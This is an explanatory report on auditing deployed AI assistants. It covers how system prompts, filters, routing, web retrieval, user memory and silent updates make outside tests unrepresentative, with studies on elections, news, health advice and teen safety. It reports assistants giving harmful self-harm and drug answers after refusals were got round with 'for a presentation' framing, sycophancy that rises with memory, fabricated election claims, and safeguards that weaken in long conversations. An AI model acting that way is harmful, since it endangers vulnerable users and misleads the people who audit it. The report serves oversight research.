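# Auditing AI assistants when the regulator cannot see the deployed system

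## What a regulator tests and what users get

An audit of an AI system independently checks it against a law, a standard or the claims of the company that built it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok are a recent and awkward subject for audits. Auditors usually work from outside the company, typing in questions and counting how many of the answers are false, biased or dangerous. Their count describes the answers they received, so it is useful only to the extent that other people receive similar ones.

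In this report, the model is the trained network, a fixed set of numbers called weights, and the provider is the company that builds or serves it. The provider adds hidden instructions, filters, a search function, tools and a memory of past conversations. Users interact only with the deployed system, which is the model together with all of these additions.

### One question, two answers

In an invented example, Anna asks ChatGPT on Monday to recommend five companies, and its list includes Tesla and Patagonia. On Thursday Ben types the same words and gets five other names. Part of the difference is chance, since a language model picks each word partly at random. But Ben has used his account for two years, and the assistant can draw on what it has stored about him. On Thursday it may also have searched the web and found pages that did not exist on Monday. OpenAI, the provider, may have changed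 the model or its instructions on Wednesday. Nobody outside the company can tell from the two lists alone which of these things happened.

Differences of this size do occur. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 users of Google's Gemini paste identical questions into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the questions repeatedly to the same models through the API, the interface that other software uses, which includes no user history. When the request for companies went through the API, the models named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's own accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. On one multiple-choice medical question, the accounts collectively produced all four possible answers, though the researchers had picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently.

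### The layers of a deployed system

The model name that a user sees in the menu does not identify a specific set of weights. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI changed the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API but kept the name. Developers could reach the new version at gpt-5.2-chat-latest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. This is an endpoint, an API address where the provider offers one named model, and the provider can replace the model behind this one without changing the name. An examiner who wants to test a version that stays fixed needs a snapshot, which is a single dated version of a model.

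OpenAI announced that update. A silent update changes an assistant's behaviour without any public notice that ties the change to a named version and date. The model's weights need not change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such updates by the layer in which they occur, and includes undisclosed changes to a safety filter.

The system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the provider adds to every conversation. The provider can change it without retraining the model.

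Filters are smaller automated systems that check a conversation for content the provider wants to block. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, two Anthropic models, they run on every request. Anthropic says they cover memory, connected apps, web search results and files as well as the user's message, so text the user didn't write can trigger a filter. The company is also adding "account trust signals" to these checks. The filters might therefore treat the same message differently depending on whether it comes from a week-old test account or a long-standing customer's account.

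When a filter flags a request, the system often sends it to another model, a step called routing. If someone asks Claude Fable 5 for help with a risky biology task, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. OpenAI also routes requests for other reasons, such as signs of acute distress (OpenAI, 2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the router works message by message and can switch models in the middle of a chat (quoted in Willison, 2025). An auditor who asks about suicide in a single unemotional sentence may therefore never reach the model that answers a person in distress.

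Providers also update filters and routes separately from the model. On 6 August 2026 Anthropic updated the biology filter for its Fable models in its own apps and on its own platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. For a while, the same model name referred to systems with different filters. Anthropic means these switches to be visible to the user, but in June 2026 it apologised for some that were not. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Fable 5 altered answers without notice when a request looked like distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations. Anthropic then made the switch visible, although people can probe a visible safeguard more easily.

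Many assistants also use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages when a user asks a question and give them to the model to answer from. This makes the results of repeat tests vary even when nobody has changed anything. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.4 three times each, through ChatGPT and again through the API, with web search on. For each pair of answers to the same question, they measured the share of cited web pages that appeared in both. This overlap averaged only 17 to 18% within one route and 10.9% between ChatGPT and the API. The diagnoses, tests and referrals mentioned in the answers overlapped more, by 62% within a route and 59% across the two.

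User context is what the system knows about the person, including earlier messages, stored memory, account type, age, location and language. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, each account keeps its own chats, memory and settings, so a new test account starts with no history. As an example of what account history can lead to, Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fitted its health advice to a user's religion and did not recommend immediate care while the user had a blood clot in the lung. An auditor with an empty account would have been very unlikely to see that answer. Small features of the question matter too. When the same team selected ChatGPT Health, a version of the assistant for medical questions, it activated for 42 of the 50 questions, and the other eight all concerned somebody else's health.

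### Chat app and API

Most testing is done through the API because it is cheap and fast to query, but the public uses the chat app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared accuracy on the two in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine benchmarks, or standard question sets, to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each question went through both routes within seconds, with memory switched off and a fresh browser for each trial. On average, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

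The results behind that average vary widely. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reading, GPT 5.4 Thinking got 94% right through the API and 75% in the app. On a test of resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73% through the API and 44% in the app. GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in the app on a test of social bias.

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app. They added system prompts that circulate online, which may be incomplete or out of date, and on a smaller set of tests they varied the settings for randomness and reasoning effort. With the system prompts, the API's answers became about as inconsistent from run to run as the app's. The accuracy gap, counting differences in either direction, barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. The remaining difference comes from layers that outsiders cannot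 set. It may even come from the weights, because the researchers could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same version of each model.

The problem is closer to actual harm in long conversations. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user voiced delusional or conspiratorial ideas. With ChatGPT-4o, the app referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as the API did, and the API showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and the app did worse. The study covered only 56 conversations, but Pu and colleagues found a similar reversal on a milder trait. With GPT-5.3, 98% of ChatGPT's answers invited the user to continue, compared with 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% and 99%. Because the gap between app and API can reverse from one model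 to the next, a regulator cannot measure it once and use it to correct later API results.

A regulator cannot test each layer of a system alone and add up the results. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace chatbot to which an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A classifier from an outside supplier labels the case a mental health crisis, and the language model bases its reply on that label. The employer ends up with a formal report on a moment of stress, even though each part may have worked as its maker intended. In systems like this, several companies each control a part, and typically none of them can see the whole.

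### The formula and the three errors

The dependence of an answer on all these layers fits in one line:

A ∼ P( · | Wₜ, Sₜ, H, Rₜ, q )

An assistant's answer can be written as A ∼ P(· | Wₜ, Sₜ, H, Rₜ, q). This means that the answer A is drawn at random from a probability distribution P over possible answers, given the variables to the right of the bar. Wₜ stands for the weights of the model the router has picked at time t. Sₜ is the system prompt at that time and, for simplicity, also includes the filters and the provider's other settings. H is the user's history and other user context, Rₜ is the set of pages retrieved at time t, and q is the question. An outside examiner chooses q, can build up a little H in a test account, and reads A.

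The regulator wants to know the harm rate in real use, which is the share of all answers people receive in, say, a year that do harm. This is an average over all users' questions and histories and over every date in the year. But the regulator measures the share of harmful answers to its own questions, from its own accounts, on one date. The two numbers can differ because the regulator's sample is too small, its mix of users is wrong, or the harm rate changes over time.

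Sampling error is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 questions and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) to the power of 1,000, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 0.3%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. ChatGPT users send billions of prompts a day, and 0.3% of one billion is three million. By the rule of three, the upper limit after n tests without a failure is roughly 3 divided by n, so lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 tests without a failure.

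All of that assumes the test questions are a fair sample of real use. The next example, which uses only invented numbers, drops that assumption.

| Kind of use (invented numbers) | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 95% | 0.01% | 0.0095% |
| Long chats with memory | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| All use | 100% | | about 0.11% |

A test made up only of short chats will converge on a failure rate of 0.01%, but the true rate across all use is eleven times that. Adding more short chats makes the estimate more precise without correcting this error. A test of 1,000 short chats has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. A sample of 1,000 chats with the same mix of short and long chats as real use would be more representative, but it would still show no failures one time in three. The regulator would do better to test long chats separately, since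 500 of them should produce about ten failures. To combine the two rates, however, it needs to know that long chats make up 5% of use, and the provider holds that figure.

An accurate audit result can become outdated. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 prompts through the API endpoint for ChatGPT-5 and compared the results with an earlier benchmark's August results for the same prompts. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar margin, although the endpoint name was the same. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the conditions under which it lapses.

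Reducing one error can increase another. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours in the chat apps, to limit the load on the providers' servers and avoid being blocked as bots. At that rate, 30,000 questions take 25 days of nonstop testing, and the assistant may well change before the test is finished.

### Who examines, and with what access

With black-box access, a regulator can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, it can inspect the model's weights and internal workings. With access to documents and staff, it can read the provider's code, records and internal test results, and interview the people who run the system.

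Each kind of access reveals different parts of the formula. Black-box access gives an examiner q and A, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that it does not allow an input or output filter to be studied separately from the rest of the system. White-box access reveals W but little about S or R, because the prompt, the filters and the search function sit outside the network. Neumann and Singh note that even a model with public weights can run inside a closed system. To learn about those layers and the mix of users, the examiner has to turn to the provider's records and staff. How much access is enough remains in dispute and depends partly on what the examiner wants to know. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered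 that inputs and outputs may be enough to show unlawful discrimination, while commenters told the agency that judging the damage from malicious use of an advanced model may require far more.

Outside examiners include regulators, who examine assistants under their own legal powers, as well as appointed auditors, university researchers and journalists. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that appointed auditors include the EU's notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate to check high-risk AI systems. University researchers produced most of the measurements above. Among journalists, the newsroom ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which in practice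 means black-box access.

Even automated questioning of a chat app can be risky for anyone without legal powers, because the provider's terms of service may forbid it. According to NTIA, deeper access could also harm others, by leaking the provider's trade secrets and defences against misuse or by exposing people's personal data during an evaluation.

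## Answers built from live web pages: tests on elections and news

When an assistant searches the web before answering, part of the answer comes from pages the provider did not write. These pages (Rₜ in the formula) can change while the model, system prompt and user stay the same.

### How retrieval works

Suppose a voter asks who is running in a state election. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries. A search system looks these up in an index, a stored record of part of the web, and ranks the pages it finds. Software then picks passages from the top pages and passes them to the model along with the question. The model writes an answer using the passages and what it learned in training, and links to some of the pages.

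OpenAI's API returns the search queries and the list of retrieved pages, so outsiders can observe some of these steps. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about US home internet, 13 times each, to GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. The model wrote roughly four queries per question and kept only 43% of the user's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user hadn't mentioned to 28%. On average it consulted 26 pages and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages its search ranked first, but under 4% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Two runs of the same question on the same day shared 15% of their cited pages.

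The order in which a model receives pages can itself affect which ones it cites. Chen and Koudas switched search off and gave the model behind ChatGPT the same eight sources in different orders. The model cited a source 60% of the time when the source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

An unchanged model can therefore answer the voter correctly on Monday and wrongly on Thursday. The search system may have dropped the official candidate list from its index or ranked an old article above it, or the website's owner may have edited the page. The model can also misread a correct page.

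### Bing Chat and the 2023 elections

Microsoft's Bing Chat, now called Copilot, was an early assistant of this type. It combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Microsoft's search index. Two European non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, tested it on the Swiss federal election of 22 October 2023 and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October (*Generative AI and elections*, 2023). Political scientists and local journalists helped them write questions about candidates, polls, voting procedures and party positions.

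From 21 August to 2 October, their software opened a new browser for each question, through internet connections in Switzerland and Germany. Each browser had a local voter's language and region settings and no user history. The team had prepared 3,515 questions but could ask only 867 of them, because Bing Chat kept blocking automated visitors and its interface kept changing. With repeats, they collected 5,759 answers, and thirteen coders checked 1,374 of these.

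| Language | Answers checked | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

The team asked the French questions only in Switzerland, so the gap between languages partly reflects differences between the elections. An evasive answer can also be right, for instance when a user asks which party to vote for.

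The repeated questions are the most informative part of the study. The team asked Bing Chat 13 times in German who was running in Hesse. On 21 August it named Volker Bouffier, who had left politics more than a year earlier. Three days later it gave the right candidates, and a week after that it named other outdated ones. It got this question right about one time in five, although the correct names were online from the start. Answers to the questions the team asked daily did not improve as the elections approached.

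The team also saved the search query and links for each answer. When they compared the answers with the linked pages, they often found that a news site or polling institute had the correct figures but Bing Chat had reported different ones. Better search results would not have prevented those errors.

AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft some of the questions before publishing its first findings in early October. Microsoft replied that it had corrected some of the answers and that Bing Chat now drew on the top search results. It also recommended the "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, but left "Balanced" as the default.

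After the elections, a researcher retested Bing Chat by hand, using questions that Microsoft had seen and others that it had not. Poll figures and answers about a Bavarian politician's scandal had improved. When asked in German for Telegram channels about the Swiss elections, Bing Chat now refused and replied in English. But in two of three runs, it still made up a story about corruption allegations against a candidate, and it repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about Bing Chat's errors among its sources.

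The retest was small, and the web had changed since the first test. The poll answers may have improved because of Microsoft's corrections or because pages were clearer after the vote. The Telegram refusals were identical each time and in the wrong language, so they look more like a rule that Microsoft added.

### The broadcasters' study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest international tests of this kind on news. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of four assistants 30 shared questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They counted an accuracy problem as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

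| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All | 45% | 31% |

The four assistants were almost level on accuracy, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini stood out because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page and it often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU thinks Gemini may have followed the instruction only by naming the broadcaster.

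Several errors came from the web pages rather than the model's general knowledge. Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the site, he had not.

Many of the broadcasters normally block assistants from reading their websites. They lifted the blocks for the test and restored them afterwards. This let them see how assistants treat their journalism, but it also gave the assistants access to pages they normally cannot read. Nobody can recreate those conditions without the broadcasters' help.

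The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. The EBU cautions against reading this as a ranking of countries or languages, since each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers and may have judged them differently. In the BBC's own results, the share fell from 51% in a December 2024 test to 37%, but the earlier test used paid versions of three of the assistants and a different set of questions.

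The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the study on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

Other tests from 2026 are more favourable to the assistants. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on 150 new multiple-choice questions a day for two weeks in February, all based on that day's BBC reporting. Many of the chatbots got over 90% right. They did worse in Hindi, and much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. In August, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat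 search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026). Neither test repeated the EBU's questions or ratings, so they can't show how far its 45% has fallen.

### How much sources and answers vary

Researchers usually measure variation in sources by overlap, which is the number of sources two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. For *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) asked four assistants the same Swiss-German consumer questions daily from January to March 2026. Average overlap from one day to the next was between 34% and 42%, depending on the topic. It was similar, between 32% and 43%, when they repeated the questions within 24 hours, so most of the daily change does not come from the passing of a day.

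How often a page is cited changes over several weeks. Chen and Koudas counted how often ChatGPT's model cited each page, and compared pages from the same website across two-week periods. Counts taken two weeks apart shared 40% of their variation, while counts taken ten weeks apart shared only 14%. Auditors can therefore treat differences between repeats mostly as chance if the audit finishes in a day, but not if it runs for a season.

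A newer model does not necessarily make retrieval steadier. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) reports running each of 80 queries 20 times on two generations of ChatGPT, with about 30% overlap in retrieved pages for both. Studies also disagree on which assistant is steadiest. When Schulte and colleagues repeated their queries, Gemini had the highest overlap in cited sources, at about 50%, and ChatGPT had the lowest. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Gemini had the lowest, at about 30%, with OpenAI's SearchGPT at 40% and Perplexity at 50%. A regulator therefore could not assume that a stability figure measured on one set of questions applies to another.

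Answers to the same question also vary from one run to the next. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers to 200 questions that call for a list. Over four days in July 2026, the researchers sent each question 50 times to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity from Germany, and did the same from the United States. Two answers to the same question named different items first 32% of the time. When one item was clearly the most frequent first choice, asking eight times was almost always enough to identify it. When two items were close, asking eight times identified the more frequent one only about half the time, and asking 25 times did so about 60% of the time.

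Switching between Germany and the United States changed the answers little on average, though for about one question in six it had a larger effect on at least one assistant's answers. The choice of assistant mattered more. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every answer, while Perplexity never listed it. Each assistant was consistent, so repeating the question to only one of them would not have revealed the disagreement.

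### What a repeated test can establish

Repeating a question shows how often an assistant gets it wrong over a given period. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked 27 times in German who would become the new member of the Swiss government, and 13 answers contained errors. If the repeats were independent, the true error rate for that question was probably between about 31% and 66%, which is a wide range but rules out a one-off mistake.

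Tests repeated over a longer period can identify recurring faults. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Models sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK.

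The auditor can ask the question again but cannot replay the original test, because the assistant will write new search queries and the index, ranking and pages may all have changed. If the answer is now correct, the auditor can't tell whether the provider fixed the system or somebody updated a web page.

The EBU's broadcasters kept the text of each answer and the addresses of its sources, but an address does not preserve the page's content from that day. An auditor can solve part of the problem by immediately copying every cited page, which makes it possible to prove later whether the answer matched it. The copies would still leave out the uncited pages. Chen and Koudas's replay had about 23 of these per question, and any of them could have influenced the answer. In a chat app, only the provider could store the full set, although EU law gives some researchers a way to request data from large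 search engines.

An auditor can also use saved pages to run a controlled experiment, switching off search and giving the model the same text each time. Chen and Koudas did this with fixed product descriptions. Across identical prompts, agreement between the model's rankings was 0.75 with fixed descriptions and 0.56 with live search, where 1 means the same order. Testing with fixed text isolates the answering step but leaves out the search, ranking and app that real users depend on.

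An auditor could test those as well by planting a document. It might publish a page about a fictional museum, change the opening hours on a known date, and ask the assistant about them every day. The model could not have learned the new hours in training, so a correct answer would have to come from retrieval. But an obscure page may never rank high enough to appear, and the assistant's treatment of it may be poor evidence of how it handles a major news site. A broadcaster could run the test on a site that already ranks well, but planting false facts about a real election could mislead voters.

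Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, also used planted documents, but to detect whether a provider trains its models on files that users upload. Their simulated auditor put a rare marker in some documents and, when the marker was present, gave good ratings to answers in an odd style, such as a string of emojis. A model trained on those documents later used that style more often when the marker appeared. On one dataset, the method caught 67% of the simulated violations and wrongly flagged 10% of the compliant models. It can detect training on uploaded files, but cannot show which pages a live search retrieves.

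### Do the test questions resemble real use?

Providers often object that outside tests do not reflect how people use their products. After Full Fact tested chatbots through the API on false claims about images and wars, Google said the charity had used outdated models through a channel that "isn't representative of how most people use AI". Google said it retested the claims on the Gemini website and Gemini consistently debunked them. OpenAI also objected to the use of the API, and to prompts that linked to social media posts instead of including the images. Google had made a similar complaint about an earlier election test, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*.

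The objection to the API has some merit, since the same question can get different answers through the API and in the app. Full Fact replied that it could not tell which model versions people were using in the apps. Google's retest is also open to question because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, by which time the model, the search results and the pages could all have changed. Outsiders cannot replay it either.

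The objection does not apply to the Bing Chat study, which used the public website with its default settings. It applies only partly to the EBU's study, which took its questions from real audience searches but added the instruction about sources. The EBU also had to choose its questions well in advance, which left out many fast-moving stories, the hardest type for assistants.

Artificial questions can also make an assistant look better than it is. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that questions written by researchers got more stable answers than questions from existing collections, one of which consists of real chatbot conversations. Stanford HAI's results on false premises suggest that artificial questions can also overstate accuracy, since people unsure of the facts will sometimes ask questions that contain mistakes. The providers have their users' real questions and could measure the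 difference. The EBU has asked them to publish their error rates regularly, by language and market.

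## Answers shaped by the user: test accounts and real conversations

An auditor can copy a real user's question word for word and still send the model a very different text. A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so for each new message the provider's software sends it one long text made up of the system prompt, the chat so far, any notes from earlier chats and the new message. Much of the user context in the formula (H) reaches the model in this form.

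### How the system learns about a user

ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024. At first it saved short notes during a chat, mainly when the user asked it to. Since April 2025, a background process has also reviewed past chats and written its own summary of the user, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version of this process in June 2026. In one of the company's examples, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names the user's camera and recommends a particular flash trigger.

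OpenAI gave the new version first to paying users in the United States, with free users and other countries to follow over several weeks. In that period, two people with the same history could get different answers because of their subscription or country.

Users seldom ask ChatGPT to save the memories it keeps about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. They searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save", and found requests for only 4% of the memories. The saved memories of 35% of participants included health information, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details unless the user asked.

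ChatGPT also estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI bases the estimate on how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new estimate may move an account from the adult version to ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra protections.

A new test account has a birthdate but no usage history from which to estimate the user's age. By giving the age as 13, an auditor can test the protections for teenagers who tell the truth. To learn what happens to a 13-year-old who claims to be 20, the auditor would have to use the account as a teenager would until the age estimate changed.

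Building a realistic history also takes a lot of work. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whose median number of sent messages was 427. Giving 100 test accounts that much history would take about 43,000 messages before the first test question.

### Three invented teenagers

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened three free ChatGPT accounts, each for an invented 13-year-old in the United States. One child was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers prepared 20 prompts for each child and spent up to two hours on each account. They also followed ChatGPT's suggestions that looked likely to lead to harmful content. When ChatGPT refused a request, they could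 usually get an answer by saying it was "for a presentation" or "for a friend". After 65 minutes, ChatGPT had written a suicide plan for the depressed child.

The group's headline figure of 53% came from a separate test, in which the researchers sent the same 60 prompts to the API 20 times each and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. The share was 44% for suicide and self-harm, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 66% for eating disorders. API requests carry no registered age or account history, so the 53% measures how the model responded to 60 provocative prompts from anybody and is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats 13-year-olds in particular.

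In the teenagers' accounts, 45 of the 60 prompts led ChatGPT to give a harmful answer, while through the API only 36 did so even once in 20 attempts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions in the app may have made ChatGPT more compliant. But the account conversations also included earlier messages, and researchers argued with refusals, so the test can't separate these causes. It also had no adult accounts for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the registered age made a difference.

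OpenAI did not directly address the findings. In a statement quoted in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), it said that some conversations start out harmless and then shift into sensitive territory, and that it was working on better ways to detect distress. The same month, it replaced GPT-4o, the model the group had tested, with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default.

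### What a user profile changes

User context can change both the assistant's answer and whether that answer is dangerous, because the same advice may suit one person and hurt another. An auditor without the context can misjudge what the assistant would tell a user and whether it would be dangerous for them.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without the students' chat histories. Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even with an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from placing any long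 text before the question.

Memory can also weaken refusals. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) connected five memory systems to five models, stored innocent memories such as a fondness for hiking, and sent harmful requests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memory and to between 25% and 29% with it, depending on the memory system. The increase occurred mainly when the memories and the request shared a theme, for instance when a user with money troubles asked about financial crime. The researchers did not test ChatGPT's own memory, so the size of the effect there is unknown. If it is similar, tests on empty accounts make ChatGPT look safer than it is.

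*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. An AI judge rated the same health and finance advice on a seven-point safety scale, with and without an invented profile of the person asking. For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) when the judge saw the profile. The team then added up to five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. This narrowed the gap between the two ratings but did not close it, so an auditor can't solve the problem by adding a line of background to every prompt. The team had not checked the judge's ratings against those of human experts, and considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

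### What donated conversations show

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scale to real conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export and donate their complete histories. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. An AI judge, this time a Gemini model, rated a response as high-risk in 21% to 26% of the health conversations, depending on the country.

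The researchers then built a profile of each user from that person's earlier conversations. When a profile existed, the judge rated the conversation again with access to it.

| Country | Conversations rated twice | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29% | 44% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26% | 43% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38% | 52% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 37% | 51% |

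About one in four conversations that had looked safe became high-risk. Fitness advice changed the most, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or heavy lifting carries little risk for a healthy adult, but it can injure someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. Auditors using standard questions would probably consider fitness one of the safer topics and spend little time on it.

These ratings measure risk, and nobody recorded whether any user came to harm. One of the researchers read 128 of the flagged conversations and found a specific fault in each, but did not check for risky answers that the judge had missed. The profiles also drew on everything relevant that users had revealed before, which may be more than ChatGPT had in its memory at the time. The higher figures therefore show what an adviser with the full history would object to, not how often ChatGPT ignored a relevant fact it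 had.

The high-risk share also rose with each major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The rise is weaker evidence against the newer models than it looks, because the researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst message. A longer conversation therefore has more chances to be rated high-risk, and the researchers think newer models may keep people talking for longer.

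### Long conversations and Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules. A test made up of single questions would miss that later answer.

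On 26 August 2025, the day the company published this statement, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in a California court. Their complaint quotes at length from his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that over several months the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, but that the company never cut off the conversations.

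According to court records quoted by PolitiFact, Adam uploaded a photograph of a noose on the day he died and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT answered and then wrote, "Whatever's behind the curiosity, we can talk about it. No judgment."

OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safety measures, in breach of the terms of use. It also said the complaint quoted the chats selectively, but it filed the fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can read only excerpts.

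Both accounts can be true. An assistant can recommend a hotline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between, and a test that only counts referrals to help would miss those answers. The court has not decided which account is right. OpenAI reports that a California court has since coordinated mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

OpenAI has also tried to make ChatGPT recognise danger across separate chats. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT now uses "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that are kept for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI did not give the rates before and after, so outsiders can't work out how many unsafe responses remain.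 A new test account has no such notes, so it may lack a protection that a real user in distress would have and make the assistant look less safe than it is.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

A regulator with the right powers can ask for company records without waiting for a lawsuit. On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require written answers from companies for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law.

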